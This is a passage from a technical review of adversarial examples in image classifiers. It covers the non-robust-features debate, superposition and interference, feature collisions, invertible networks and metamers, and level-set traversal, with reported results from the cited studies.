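The second experiment tested whether fragile patterns alone are enough to train a classifier. Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong class for each training picture, used PGD with an l2 bound of 0.5 to make a standard classifier favour that class, and relabelled the picture to match. In one version, the wrong class was always the next one in CIFAR-10's list, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every dog was labelled "frog". To a person, every label in this training set is wrong. The researchers trained a network on it from scratch and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

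A network that learned from the visible patterns in this training set would call an ordinary cat a deer. Only the perturbations connect the label "deer" to anything that ordinary pictures of deer contain. The new network classified 43.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, and gave the shifted label to only 16.2%. With wrong classes chosen at random, accuracy was 63.3%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 64.4% with shifted labels and 87.9% with random ones.

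Another version of the experiment used perturbations made to fool a robust classifier, which should make little use of fragile patterns. The new network classified only 5.8% of test pictures correctly and gave the shifted label to 65.5%. It had learned, for example, to label cats as deer, as a person would if taught from the same pictures and labels.

The perturbations made with a standard classifier must therefore contain something that helps classify new pictures. If they exploited only one network's quirks, a second network couldn't have learned anything from them that applies to unmodified pictures.

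Adversarial examples may also transfer because networks trained on similar pictures are likely to find the same predictive patterns, so a perturbation that reverses a pattern can fool all of them. Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea by training five network designs on pictures perturbed to fool a ResNet-50, with the shifted labels. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned the most from these pictures. This result fits the explanation, but five designs are too few to confirm it.

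### Objections and replies

The online journal Distill published several commentaries on the paper in August 2019. The original team answered them in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019).

One objection is that the network trained on random labels could have learned partly from visible patterns. Suppose one such pattern, a robust feature, is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.1. The random labels are initially unrelated to this feature. But a perturbation towards "cat" raises it by 0.1 and one towards "dog" lowers it by the same amount, so the feature becomes weakly correlated with the new labels. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a linear classifier on only ten robust features. It scored 23.5% with the random labels and 6.81%, worse than guessing, with the shifted ones. Visible patterns may therefore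 account for some of the 63.3% accuracy in the original experiment with random labels, and Goh's 23.5% is only a lower bound. But Goh found no sign that they contributed to the 43.7% with shifted labels. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the version with shifted labels partly to prevent this problem.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations mattered. Wallace briefly trained a CIFAR-10 network to 63.1% test accuracy and kept only the 18,768 training pictures it misclassified, labeled with its wrong answers. A second network trained on these unmodified pictures reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. Wallace also used a digit classifier to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labeled "8". A network trained on the clothing pictures then classified 91.04% of real digits correctly. Wallace concluded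 that the wrong labels contain information about the network that produced them, and that a new network can partly recover what the first one learned, which researchers call distillation.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted the description but not the criticism. A half-trained network might, for example, call a horse on grass a frog because it associates green backgrounds with frogs. A second network trained on this mistake can learn the same association, which helps it recognize real frogs. In their view, distillation passes on useful features, as they had originally claimed. Wallace's results still show that a network can learn from wrong labels without any perturbations, so this kind of learning isn't unique to adversarial examples.

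The most direct challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who built perturbations that fool one network but contain almost nothing that another can learn from. Nakkiran trained ten extra networks on the same task and changed the quantity that PGD minimises to

L(f, x, wrong label) + average over the ten networks of L(fᵢ, x, correct label).

The first term pushes the target network f towards the wrong label, while the second keeps the other ten networks on the correct label. Exploiting a pattern that all the networks use would raise the second term, so the perturbation has to exploit weaknesses specific to f. With an l∞ bound of 8/255, these perturbations fooled the target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD perturbations fooled the target 99.6% of the time and the new network 52.1% of the time.

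Nakkiran then repeated the training experiment with the shifted labels. With an l2 bound of 2.5, a network trained on ordinary PGD perturbations classified 33.2% of normal test pictures correctly. A network trained on Nakkiran's perturbations classified only 2.8% correctly and gave the shifted label to 70.8%. Ordinary PGD also gave a less clear result than in the original paper. Under the l∞ bound, the network trained on ordinary PGD perturbations gave the shifted label more often than the correct one (40.4% against 23.7%), so visible patterns had more influence than fragile ones.

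Nakkiran also created a task in which the data have no fragile patterns. Every image is almost entirely black or white, with slight noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, a simple linear classifier can tolerate changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But after a ResNet18 had memorised nearly all its 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel changed its answer on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust, so the vulnerability came from overfitting, or learning accidental details of the training set.

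Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that useful fragile features exist, so fixing every bug would still leave networks vulnerable. They hadn't meant to deny that bugs can cause adversarial examples, or to say that the data are the only cause. They added that Nakkiran's perturbations fit their explanation of transfer, because the perturbations don't transfer between networks and training on them doesn't help a network classify normal images either. Both kinds of adversarial example evidently exist, and standard attacks often find the kind that transfers.

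The definitions also have weaknesses. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that the sum of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one can count as useful and non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows this but argue that their experiment rules it out. If the original network had relied on such sums, a perturbation would reverse only the useless part, leaving the robust part attached to the wrong label, and the new network would fail on ordinary pictures. Nakkiran went further and called the definition vacuous, because every robust feature has a fragile counterpart that agrees with it on all real data. The case for fragile features therefore depends mainly on the experiments.

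### Do the patterns help with other kinds of learning?

All these experiments used supervised learning, in which a network learns from labels. In self-supervised learning, a network trains on unlabelled pictures, for example by filling in hidden patches or removing added noise. Researchers can then test what it has learned by training a simple linear classifier on its activations. If fragile patterns describe the content of pictures, they should be useful in self-supervised learning too.

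In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that non-robust features mostly do not stay useful across different kinds of learning. They filtered pictures to keep either robust or non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues had, and trained networks on them with supervised learning and three self-supervised methods. For each method, they divided the accuracy on filtered pictures by the accuracy on ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the lowest ratios were 0.672 and 0.134. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one kind of learning.

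Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between methods, though well between different designs of supervised network. An attack built for contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar activations to altered copies of the same picture, reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%. An attack aimed at classification itself reduced it to 0.78%. When Li and colleagues simplified the contrastive attack so that it only pushed a picture's activations away from their original values, it transferred better, and accuracy fell to 33.20%.

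These results narrow the original claim but don't overturn it. Ilyas and colleagues defined usefulness as correlation with the label, while Li and colleagues apply a stricter test. Part of the gap may also come from how the pictures were made. A picture filtered for non-robust features still mostly looks like its random starting picture, and only faint changes connect it to its label. Supervised training encourages a network to use those changes, but self-supervised training doesn't use labels, so the network may learn to represent the clearly visible, unrelated object instead.

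Li and colleagues also used AutoAttack to retest the robustness gained from training on filtered pictures. A supervised network scored about 19% with an l2 bound of 0.5, close to the original 21.85%, and about 12% with an l∞ bound of 4/255. When the researchers made the filtered pictures with an l∞-robust network and trained on them with all four methods, the lowest score was 0.23%. The first experiment's main finding therefore holds under a stronger attack, but only for supervised learning and at a modest level. It doesn't support the broader idea that robust features in the data are enough to produce a robust network.

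### Storing more features than there is room for

Neither experiment examines how a network represents these patterns. One proposal comes from interpretability research, which tries to work out what the activations inside a network mean. Researchers in this field use "feature" more narrowly, for a property of the input, such as a curve or a dog's snout, that a network represents as a direction in its activations. We can picture a layer with two activations as a flat surface and each feature as an arrow on it. The further the activations extend along an arrow, the more strongly the network represents that feature.

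Features stored as directions at right angles don't interfere with each other, but two activations have room for only two such directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can store more features than this by using directions that aren't at right angles, which they call superposition. They trained a network to compress five features into two activations and then recover them. When the features occurred often, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 90% of inputs, the network stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

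The arrows in a regular pentagon are 72° apart. If each has a length of 1, the overlap between two neighbours is cos 72° = 0.31, and the overlap between two arrows that aren't neighbours is cos 144° = −0.81. With a₁ to a₅ for the true strengths of the features, the network reads the strength of feature 1 as

a₁ + 0.31(a₂ + a₅) − 0.81(a₃ + a₄).

Suppose feature 1 has a strength of 0.6, the others are absent, and the network counts a feature as present above 0.5. An attacker adds 0.1 of feature 3 and 0.1 of feature 4. The reading for feature 1 falls to 0.6 − 0.16 = 0.44, so the network no longer detects it, even though feature 1 hasn't changed. With five activations, each feature could have a direction perpendicular to the others, and the reading would stay at 0.6.

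Interference of this kind does little harm on ordinary inputs, because few features are present at once and the network can learn to ignore weak readings. An attacker can create combinations of features that ordinary inputs almost never contain. A large network has many overlaps, though each may be tiny. If 1,000 features each overlap with a target by 0.02, adding 0.02 of each shifts the target's reading by 0.4. These small contributions add up in the same way as the pixel changes in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier.

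Elhage and colleagues measured the effect by perturbing their small networks' inputs by up to a tenth of the average input size. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition increased, and it closely followed the number of features stored per activation. More training data wouldn't necessarily help, because superposition can be the best solution even with unlimited data. Still, they were reluctant to guess how much of the vulnerability in practical networks comes from superposition.

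### Testing the link in both directions

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended these experiments using small networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 activations. They first changed the amount of superposition by making features rarer. The networks generally became easier to attack, although vulnerability dipped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. They then made the networks more robust through adversarial training, and superposition fell. The average overlap between features was about twice as large in an ordinary network as in a robust one. Some robust networks were harder to attack than their superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of features probably matters as well as their number.

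In ResNet18, a practical network, Gorton and Lewis could test whether robustness affects superposition but not the reverse, because nobody had a way to adjust superposition directly. They compared versions of the network that other researchers had trained against attacks of different strengths. To estimate superposition, they used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild another network's activations from a few features at a time. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of more robust versions more accurately, as would be expected if those versions packed in fewer features. This evidence is indirect. A robust network's activations might also be easier to rebuild because they vary in fewer ways, whether or not the features overlap.

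In the last group of layers, an ordinary picture activated 126 autoencoder features on average, and a picture attacked with PGD activated 351. FGSM, the weaker one-step attack, barely changed the number. An attack that works through interference should activate many features at once, so the increase under PGD is a second piece of evidence for interference, though an attack could also activate many features for other reasons.

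Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether interference predicts the perturbation itself. Their artificial task gives a network some evidence for each of several classes, and the network has to name the class with the most. Since the correct answer is a simple sum, the researchers could check that a perturbation hadn't changed it. For a linear network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer, they proved that the most efficient way to favour class k over class j is

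δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ).

Here Wₑ holds the weights leading into the narrow layer, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions the network uses to score the two classes. If the class directions overlap, this perturbation also changes the evidence for unrelated classes. PGD does not use the formula, but its perturbations matched the predicted direction closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the layer was wide enough to give each class its own direction, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

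The same setting suggests why attacks transfer between networks. Separately trained networks arranged the input features differently when those features varied independently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the features tended to occur together in a fixed pattern, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the logits. They checked whether an attack that makes a classifier label a truck as a car also shifts the scores of other classes, such as "horse" and "ship", as the overlaps predict. The correlation between the predicted and actual shifts was 0.89 when the layer had two activations for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten. The higher correlation came from an unusually poor classifier, which labelled only 58.7% of pictures correctly, compared with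 89.3% for the wider one. But strong weight decay, a common technique that keeps a network's weights small, had a similar effect without a narrow layer. It reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Crowding also occurs outside artificial cases. A standard ResNet-18 computes its 1,000 ImageNet logits from 512 activations, so the class directions can't all be at right angles to each other.

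### Are the two explanations rivals?

Gorton and Lewis take seriously the possibility that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples. In their reinterpretation of the experiment with labels that look wrong, a new network can learn from the perturbations because they contain interfering combinations of features that are useful in their own right, even though the combinations look like noise. A fragile pattern would then be a side effect of how a network stores ordinary patterns, not a separate kind of pattern in the picture.

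Stevinson and colleagues present superposition as a complement to the earlier explanation. They argue that a feature can be robust if the network stores it at right angles to the directions that determine its answer, and fragile if it overlaps with them. The training data still matter, because how the network arranges features depends partly on which ones tend to occur together. Both explanations can therefore account for the effect of changing the training pictures, and for why adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on similar data.

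The evidence fits this more modest view better. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it. In their own classifiers, for example, which had ten activations for ten classes, interference between the class directions explained little about the attacks, yet attacks still succeeded. Interference in earlier layers might have helped them succeed, but the researchers didn't measure it. To find out how much superposition contributes to vulnerability in practical networks, researchers would need to vary it throughout a network while keeping the training data and accuracy the same.

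Nakkiran's black and white images are hard to explain either way. They contain no fragile patterns that predict the label, and a network needs only one feature, overall brightness, to classify them, but overfitting still made the network vulnerable. Salvatore and colleagues propose another cause, the geometry of the huge set of images that a network confidently assigns to each class.

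## How can an image's meaning change while the network's response stays the same?

A network's response stays the same when a change to the image affects only information the network discards, or when the effects of several changes cancel out. Every classifier discards most of its input, so different images that produce the same response always exist, and researchers can construct them in several ways. One method gradually turns a picture of a goose into a picture of a Scottish terrier while the network keeps classifying it as a goose with almost complete confidence.

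### Where information gets lost

ReLU sets every negative number to zero, discarding its size. Li, Zhang and Malik (2019), in *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets*, derived a lower bound on the number of dimensions in which an input can therefore change without affecting a layer's activations. Suppose a layer has d inputs, and a picture makes N₊ of its units positive before ReLU. Another input produces the same activations if it gives those units the same values and keeps all the others at or below zero. Each positive unit rules out at most one dimension of change, so at least d − N₊ remain. For example, if an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, makes 100 units in the first layer positive, the inputs that share its activations form a region with at least 684 dimensions.

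Subsampling, which shrinks a layer's output, also loses information. A common form, max pooling, keeps only the largest number in each small group. It reduces 2, 5 and 9 to 9, and the result would still be 9 if the 2 were −40.

Multiplying different inputs by a table of weights can give the same result. A unit that computes x₁ + 2x₂ gives the same result if x₁ rises by 2 and x₂ falls by 1. The changes that affect none of a layer's units make up the null space of its weights, and a layer with fewer outputs than inputs always allows such changes. In *Exact Feature Collisions in Neural Networks*, Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2022) counted the independent changes of this kind in trained networks. One was ViT-Base, a vision transformer that cuts a picture into square patches and begins by multiplying each patch by the same table of weights. Thirteen independent patterns have no effect on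 the result of this first step. In theory, adding them to a picture at any strength leaves the network's output exactly the same. In practice, rounding errors of up to about 10⁻⁷ can grow from layer to layer.

Ozbulak and colleagues list 84 such patterns for the first layer of ResNet-50. But the network's patches overlap, so a change must leave the response to several patches unchanged at once. This allows less freedom to change the image than 84 patterns would if the patches didn't overlap.

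The overall reduction from 150,528 input values to 1,000 logits loses the most information. A ReLU network computes a linear function near a given image, so the image can change slightly in at least 149,528 independent directions without changing any logit.

### When the loss does harm

A classifier needs most of this freedom to group varied pictures of the same thing. We can't tell from the number of ignored directions how they affect a picture's meaning. The null-space patterns, for instance, look like a regular texture laid over the photograph. If the texture is faint, people still recognise the object, and the network is right to ignore the change. If the texture is strong enough to hide the object, the network's confidence stays the same, but the result is a fooling image rather than an invariance-based example.

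Li, Zhang and Malik came closer to changing an image's meaning. They trained a small network that classified 96.64% of MNIST test digits correctly. Starting from a different digit, they adjusted the pixels until the activations in the first layer nearly matched those of a target image, a 7. They made five such images, none of which looked like a 7, and mixed them at random to produce 2,000 more. The network labelled all 2,000 as 7s, with confidence that rounded to 1.0.

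Li, Zhang and Malik also tried this on VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, using only combinations of patches from real photographs. They started from a picture of a church and matched the activations of a cleaver. The network classified all 2,000 mixtures as cleavers, with an average confidence of 0.80. They argue that more training data could change the size of these regions but cannot remove them in general, because they come from the activation function.

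These matches are approximate. To get exact ones, researchers needed a network that keeps all its information until the very end.

### A network that runs backwards

Jacobsen and colleagues built such a network, which they call a fully invertible RevNet. It consists entirely of layers that can be undone. The simplest kind splits its input into two halves, a and b, and adds to b some function of a:

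(a, b) → (a, b + f(a))

To reverse the step, we calculate f(a) again and subtract it. If a is 3, b is 5 and f(3) is 10, the layer outputs 3 and 15, and 15 − 10 gives back the 5. The function f can contain ReLUs and lose information, because reversing the step doesn't require inverting f. Later layers change the other half in the same way.

A network built from such layers has as many outputs as inputs. In the ImageNet version, 1,000 of the outputs serve as the logits, written zₛ. The classifier ignores all the others, written zₙ, which Jacobsen and colleagues call nuisance variables. Because the network is invertible, they could combine two pictures:

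1. Run picture A through the network and keep its logits.
2. Run picture B through the network and keep its unused variables.
3. Put the two sets of numbers together and run the network backwards to get a new picture, x = F⁻¹(zₛ of A, zₙ of B).

The new picture must have exactly A's logits, since running the network forwards undoes the last step. We can't be sure in advance what it will look like, because the combination may never occur in real data. Jacobsen and colleagues found that it looked like B, apart from occasional coloured artefacts. A picture that looks like B therefore gets the same probabilities as A for all 1,000 classes. They found the same effect with images of digits.

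For example, the two-number classifier from earlier, with score s = 0.1x₁ + 5x₂, becomes invertible if we keep x₁ as an unused second output. Picture A, at (1, 0), has a score of 0.1. Picture B, at (−1, 0), has an unused output of −1. To combine A's score with B's unused output, we set x₁ to −1 and solve 0.1 = −0.1 + 5x₂, which gives x₂ = 0.04. The result, (−1, 0.04), is the invariance-based example from before, which is almost identical to B but has A's score.

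The network classified reasonably well by the standards of 2018, despite being invertible. The table gives its error rates on ImageNet. Top-1 error is the share of pictures for which the highest-scoring class is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which the correct class is not among the five highest-scoring.

| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Fully invertible RevNet | 29.50% | 11.30% |
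| VGG-19 | 28.70% | 9.90% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.43% | 10.80% |
| ResNet-50 | 24.70% | 7.89% |
| iRevNet-300 (invertible up to its final layer) | 26.70% | not given |

Jacobsen and colleagues call their combined pictures logit metamers. (Other researchers use "model metamers" for images synthesised from noise to match a natural picture's activations.) To show that the meaning has changed, Jacobsen and colleagues rely on the pictures themselves, including a randomly chosen batch, rather than a test with human observers.

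### A test that needs no human judgment

The task with two concentric spheres avoids this problem, because a point's distance from the centre determines its true label. Jacobsen and colleagues used spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 10. They trained an invertible network on 500,000 points, and it correctly classified all 100,000 new points.

On a flat slice of the space through two random data points, the network's predictions changed where they should, but on a slice through a data point and one of its metamers, a point could move from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. The network had therefore failed to learn the distance from the centre, despite its perfect score.

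The unused outputs still contained the missing information. A second classifier, trained on those outputs alone, also scored 100% and did not make this mistake on the same slice. Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that a shortage of training data was not the cause. But the comparison is a little unfair because they chose the slice to expose the first classifier's mistake. An attack designed for the second classifier might also have succeeded.

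They also cite earlier work on the same task, in which non-invertible networks learned to ignore up to 60% of the dimensions that affect the label and still achieved almost perfect accuracy.

### Matching activations by gradient descent

An ordinary network cannot run backwards, so finding a match in one requires a search. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, had already developed one, now usually called feature matching. It takes a source picture and a guide picture, and looks for a small change to the source that gives it the guide's activations. With φ for the activations at a chosen layer, the problem is

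minimise ‖φ(x) − φ(guide)‖² subject to ‖x − source‖∞ ≤ δ.

In most of the experiments, δ was 10 of the 255 brightness levels, a change that people hardly notice. The objective depends only on the similarity of the activations, not on the images' classes.

Sabour and colleagues tested the method mainly on CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, using the 4,096 activations just before the logits. The search reduced the distance between the source's and the guide's activations to about 12% of its original value. With δ at 5, 32% of the distance remained, and with δ at 25, 5% remained. For 100 random pairs, the network assigned the altered picture to the guide's class 95 times and never to the source's class. In about 70% of pairs, the altered picture's activations also had the same three nearest neighbours as the guide's. By these measures, the network could barely distinguish the altered picture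 from the guide, which is a stronger result than a change of class.

Such a picture is a sensitivity-based example relative to its source and an approximate invariance-based one relative to its guide.

Sabour and colleagues also used their method to test two possible causes. If the linear explanation were right, a linear approximation of the network around the source should be enough to find the match. With that approximation, the distance never fell below 80% of its original value, but with the real network it fell to 50% or less even at the second layer. Next they replaced CaffeNet's learned weights with random ones. The remaining distance was again 12% when the random weights were at right angles to one another, and 26% with ordinary random weights. Feature matching therefore doesn't depend on anything the network has learned, which suggests that the architecture is one factor. But an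 untrained network's activations have no particular connection with meaning, so the result doesn't explain why training fails to create one.

The method worked less reliably on handwritten digits and low-resolution pictures, where Sabour and colleagues sometimes had to loosen the bound until traces of the guide became visible. The matches were also specific to each network. Other networks misclassified 54% of the altered pictures on average, but usually not as the guide's class.

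Jacobsen and colleagues used feature matching to check that their own finding did not depend on invertibility. Their target was a standard ResNet-152. They removed the bound on the size of the change and matched the 1,000 logits instead of a hidden layer, by minimising the average squared difference

(1/1000) Σₖ (zₖ(x) − zₖ(A))²

over 3,000 steps of gradient descent. Starting from various pictures, they found versions that still showed the original content but had approximately A's logits. An invertible network gives an exact answer in a single backward pass, while this search takes thousands of steps and always leaves some difference. Still, the match covers all 1,000 logits, not just the final answer.

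Vision transformers, which have a very different design, show the same weakness. *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025) applied gradient-based matching to transformers for medical images. It found that very different images could produce very similar activations, and that an imperceptible change to an image could alter its activations greatly.

The search method also affects which images researchers find. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) uses a gradient-free search for varied images that keep a unit's response the same. In both transformers and convolutional networks, searching for variation in the raw pixels produced images much harder to interpret than searching for variation at middle or late layers. The strangest-looking images that get the same response are therefore not necessarily typical of all the images that do.

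### Following a path of constant confidence

Feature matching finds individual pictures but doesn't show whether they belong to one continuous region or to separate pockets. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, using an algorithm called Level Set Traversal. A level set contains all the pictures to which a network gives a certain confidence for a class, such as 0.99 for "goose". A superlevel set contains all the pictures that get at least that confidence. Salvatore and colleagues call a superlevel set a perceptual manifold when the confidence is high.

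The algorithm relies on the fact that a small move changes the loss in proportion to how far it goes along the gradient, so a move at right angles to the gradient leaves the loss almost unchanged. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, there are 150,527 independent directions at right angles to the gradient. We can therefore choose nearly any target image, remove the part of the move that lies along the gradient, and still head almost straight for the target.

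Starting from a source picture, each step works as follows:

1. Calculate the difference between the target picture and the current one, Δx = x_target − x.
2. Calculate g, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the source's class.
3. Remove the part of Δx that is parallel to g, and move a small fraction, η, of what remains.
4. Change each pixel value by at most ε in the direction that lowers the loss, to restore any confidence lost because the level set curves.
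5. Stop if the confidence has fallen more than δ below the source's. Otherwise, repeat.

In one formula, with "clamp" for limiting every entry to between −ε and ε, the update is

x_new = x + η(Δx − (g·Δx / ‖g‖²) g) − clamp(εg).

For ImageNet, Balasubramanian and colleagues set η to 0.01, ε to 0.002 and δ to 0.2, and ran 400 steps. They averaged the correction over successive steps to smooth the path.

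We can try this on the two-number classifier, starting at (1, 0) with (−1, 0) as the target. The difference is (−2, 0), and the gradient is parallel to (0.1, 5). Removing the part of the difference parallel to the gradient leaves about (−1.999, 0.04). Because this classifier's score is linear, we can make the whole move in one step, without correction. It ends at (−0.999, 0.04), where the score is still 0.1. This is almost the same point we reached by combining logits and unused variables.

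In the paper's main example, the source image is a goose, the target is a Scottish terrier and the network is a standard ResNet-50. The intermediate images change gradually from bird to dog, and the network classifies all of them as "goose" with very high confidence. Balasubramanian and colleagues then took five images from different classes and used every pair as source and target. In each case, the result looked almost exactly like the target, but the network still assigned it the source's class.

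### How close the results come

A larger test used about 1,000 source pictures with five random targets each. It compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, using one version of each network with ordinary training and another with adversarial training under an l∞ bound of 4/255. The first table shows how far the results were from their targets. The typical pixel difference is a root mean square. LPIPS compares the activations of another network and is meant to track human judgment. Identical pictures have a structural similarity of 1 and an LPIPS of 0.

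| Network | Typical pixel difference | l∞ distance | Structural similarity | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.008 | 0.046 | 0.990 | 0.002 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.029 | 0.746 | 0.915 | 0.057 |
| DeiT-S, standard | 0.011 | 0.116 | 0.973 | 0.024 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.046 | 0.821 | 0.898 | 0.219 |

For the standard ResNet-50, the typical difference was about 2 of the 255 brightness levels, and the largest was about 12. The final "goose" is so close to a real photograph of a terrier that it could also be called an ordinary adversarial example of the terrier.

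Very little slowed the algorithm down. If each step covers 1% of the remaining distance, 100 steps should reduce that distance to about 37% of its earlier value. In a separate test on 500 pictures, the difference shrank at almost exactly this rate, with typical values of 0.141 after 100 steps, 0.052 after 200 and 0.019 after 300. The confidence correction was necessary, because without it the final difference was 0.093 instead of 0.008, but a correction a tenth of the usual size worked just as well.

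Adversarially trained networks were harder to fool in this way. The l∞ distance of 0.746 means that the most altered pixel value typically differed from the target's by about three-quarters of the full range. Most values differed far less, typically by about 7 levels. The resulting images sometimes contained visible traces of the source, especially for the robust DeiT-S. Balasubramanian and colleagues judged that the images still looked much more like the target's class than the source's, based on inspection and image measures rather than a panel of observers.

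### The shape of the region

Although the algorithm can follow a curved path, Balasubramanian and colleagues found that a straight line from the source image to the result usually stayed within the high-confidence region. On a standard ResNet-50, the average confidence in the source's class along these lines was 0.96. They describe the region as star-like because the lines extend from the source towards pictures of every other class. Confidence collapsed even slightly past the end of a line.

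Ordinary targeted attacks give a quite different result in the same test. The researchers altered a source picture until the network gave it the target's class, then drew a straight line between the altered picture and the real target. Across 1,000 pairs, the median confidence in the target's class was high at both ends and almost zero in between. The network can therefore confidently put two pictures in the same class even if its confidence drops along the straight line between them.

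The researchers also measured confidence across triangles, in addition to single lines. The corners of each triangle were a source image and two images generated from it, and the points inside were weighted averages of the three. The researchers sampled 66 points per triangle and recorded the network's confidence in the source image's class at each point.

| Network | Confidence at the source | Average along the lines | Average over the triangles | Share of triangle within 0.1 of the source's confidence | Share within 0.3 |
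|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 51% | 54% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 79% | 88% |
| DeiT-S, standard | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 67% | 73% |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 43% | 76% |

Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training "demonstrably exacerbates under-sensitivity". The ResNet-50 results support this. Adversarial training raised average confidence over the triangles from 0.56 to 0.83, even though confidence at the source fell. The researchers acknowledge that the trend is less clear for DeiT-S. Its average confidence over the triangles fell from 0.68 to 0.59, partly because the robust network is less confident in general. The share of the triangle within 0.3 of the source's confidence rose slightly, but the share within 0.1 fell from 67% to 43%.

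The triangles also don't cover equivalent regions, because the results for robust networks stop further from their targets. Confidence over the triangles depends on how many steps the algorithm has run. For the standard ResNet-50, it was 0.91 after 100 steps but 0.56 after 400. A fairer comparison would stop the algorithm on the standard network when its results are about as far from the targets as the robust network's. Measured by typical pixel difference, they match between 200 and 300 steps, when the standard network's average confidence was between 0.70 and 0.61. The robust ResNet-50's 0.83 is still higher, so the difference in distance probably explains only part of the increase.

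Results on CIFAR-10 are also mixed. Average confidence over the triangles was 0.86 for the standard network and 0.89, 0.87 and 0.79 for three adversarially trained ones. The three robust networks were much less confident at the source, but they were more uniform relative to that level. Their confidence was no more than 0.1 below its source value over more than 99% of the triangle, compared with 81% for the standard network. But their results were also five to six times as far from the targets. The general claim about adversarial training therefore has good support for one ImageNet network, partial support on CIFAR-10 and little support for DeiT-S.

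These measurements cover the confidence for only one class, which is a weaker test than matching all the logits. Two pictures can both get 0.99 for "goose" while the network divides the remaining 0.01 differently among the other 999 classes. The method adds evidence that these regions are connected and extend in a great many directions. Balasubramanian and colleagues note that if a class's region extended towards only one other class, developers could train the network on more examples of that pair. Since it extends towards pictures of every class, they expect such a simple fix to fail.

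### Why training leaves evidence unused

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute much of this excessive invariance to the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the network gives the correct class a higher probability. If one cue is enough to make that probability high on the training pictures, the network can achieve a low loss without using any others. It can then reduce the loss further by using the same cue to make its logits larger.

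They express the argument using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces our uncertainty about another. An invertible network loses nothing, so all the information that a picture x contains about its label y must be somewhere in the outputs:

I(y; x) = I(y; zₛ) + I(y; zₙ | zₛ)

The first term on the right is the information about the label in the logits. The second is the information the unused variables add once we know the logits. Ordinary training optimizes only the first term. When the logits predict the label perfectly, the second term is zero, even though the unused variables may also contain all the information about the label.

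Suppose the ten digits are equally common, so identifying one takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits of information. If someone adds a single bright pixel to every training picture, in a different position for each digit, that pixel alone provides all 3.32 bits. The digit's shape provides nearly as much on its own, but it adds no information once the pixel's position is known. A network can therefore minimize cross-entropy on the training pictures without learning the shape.

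Jacobsen and colleagues ran this experiment on a version of MNIST they call shiftMNIST. A ResNet and an invertible network both learned to classify the training images, which included the extra pixel, without error. When the researchers removed the pixel from the test images, the ResNet misclassified 73.8% of them and the invertible network 57.1%, although the digits were still legible. In another version, each digit had its own type of background texture during training and a random one at test time. The error rates were then 87.8% for the ResNet and 73.7% for the invertible network, compared with about 90% for random guessing.

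Ordinary MNIST gives more natural evidence than the planted cues, which make the argument easy to test but are unusually convenient. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a separate classifier on only the unused variables of an invertible digit network. It got 34 of the 10,000 test digits wrong (0.34%), compared with 39 (0.39%) for the network's own logits. The difference is too small to show that the unused variables are better, but they clearly contain almost everything needed to identify a digit. In real pictures, the logits and the unused variables always belong to the same image, so ordinary training never penalises a network for ignoring one of them. The metamers combine logits from one image with unused variables from another, so that the two indicate different labels. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore propose an additional training objective, independence cross-entropy, which discourages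 a network from leaving information about the label in the unused variables.

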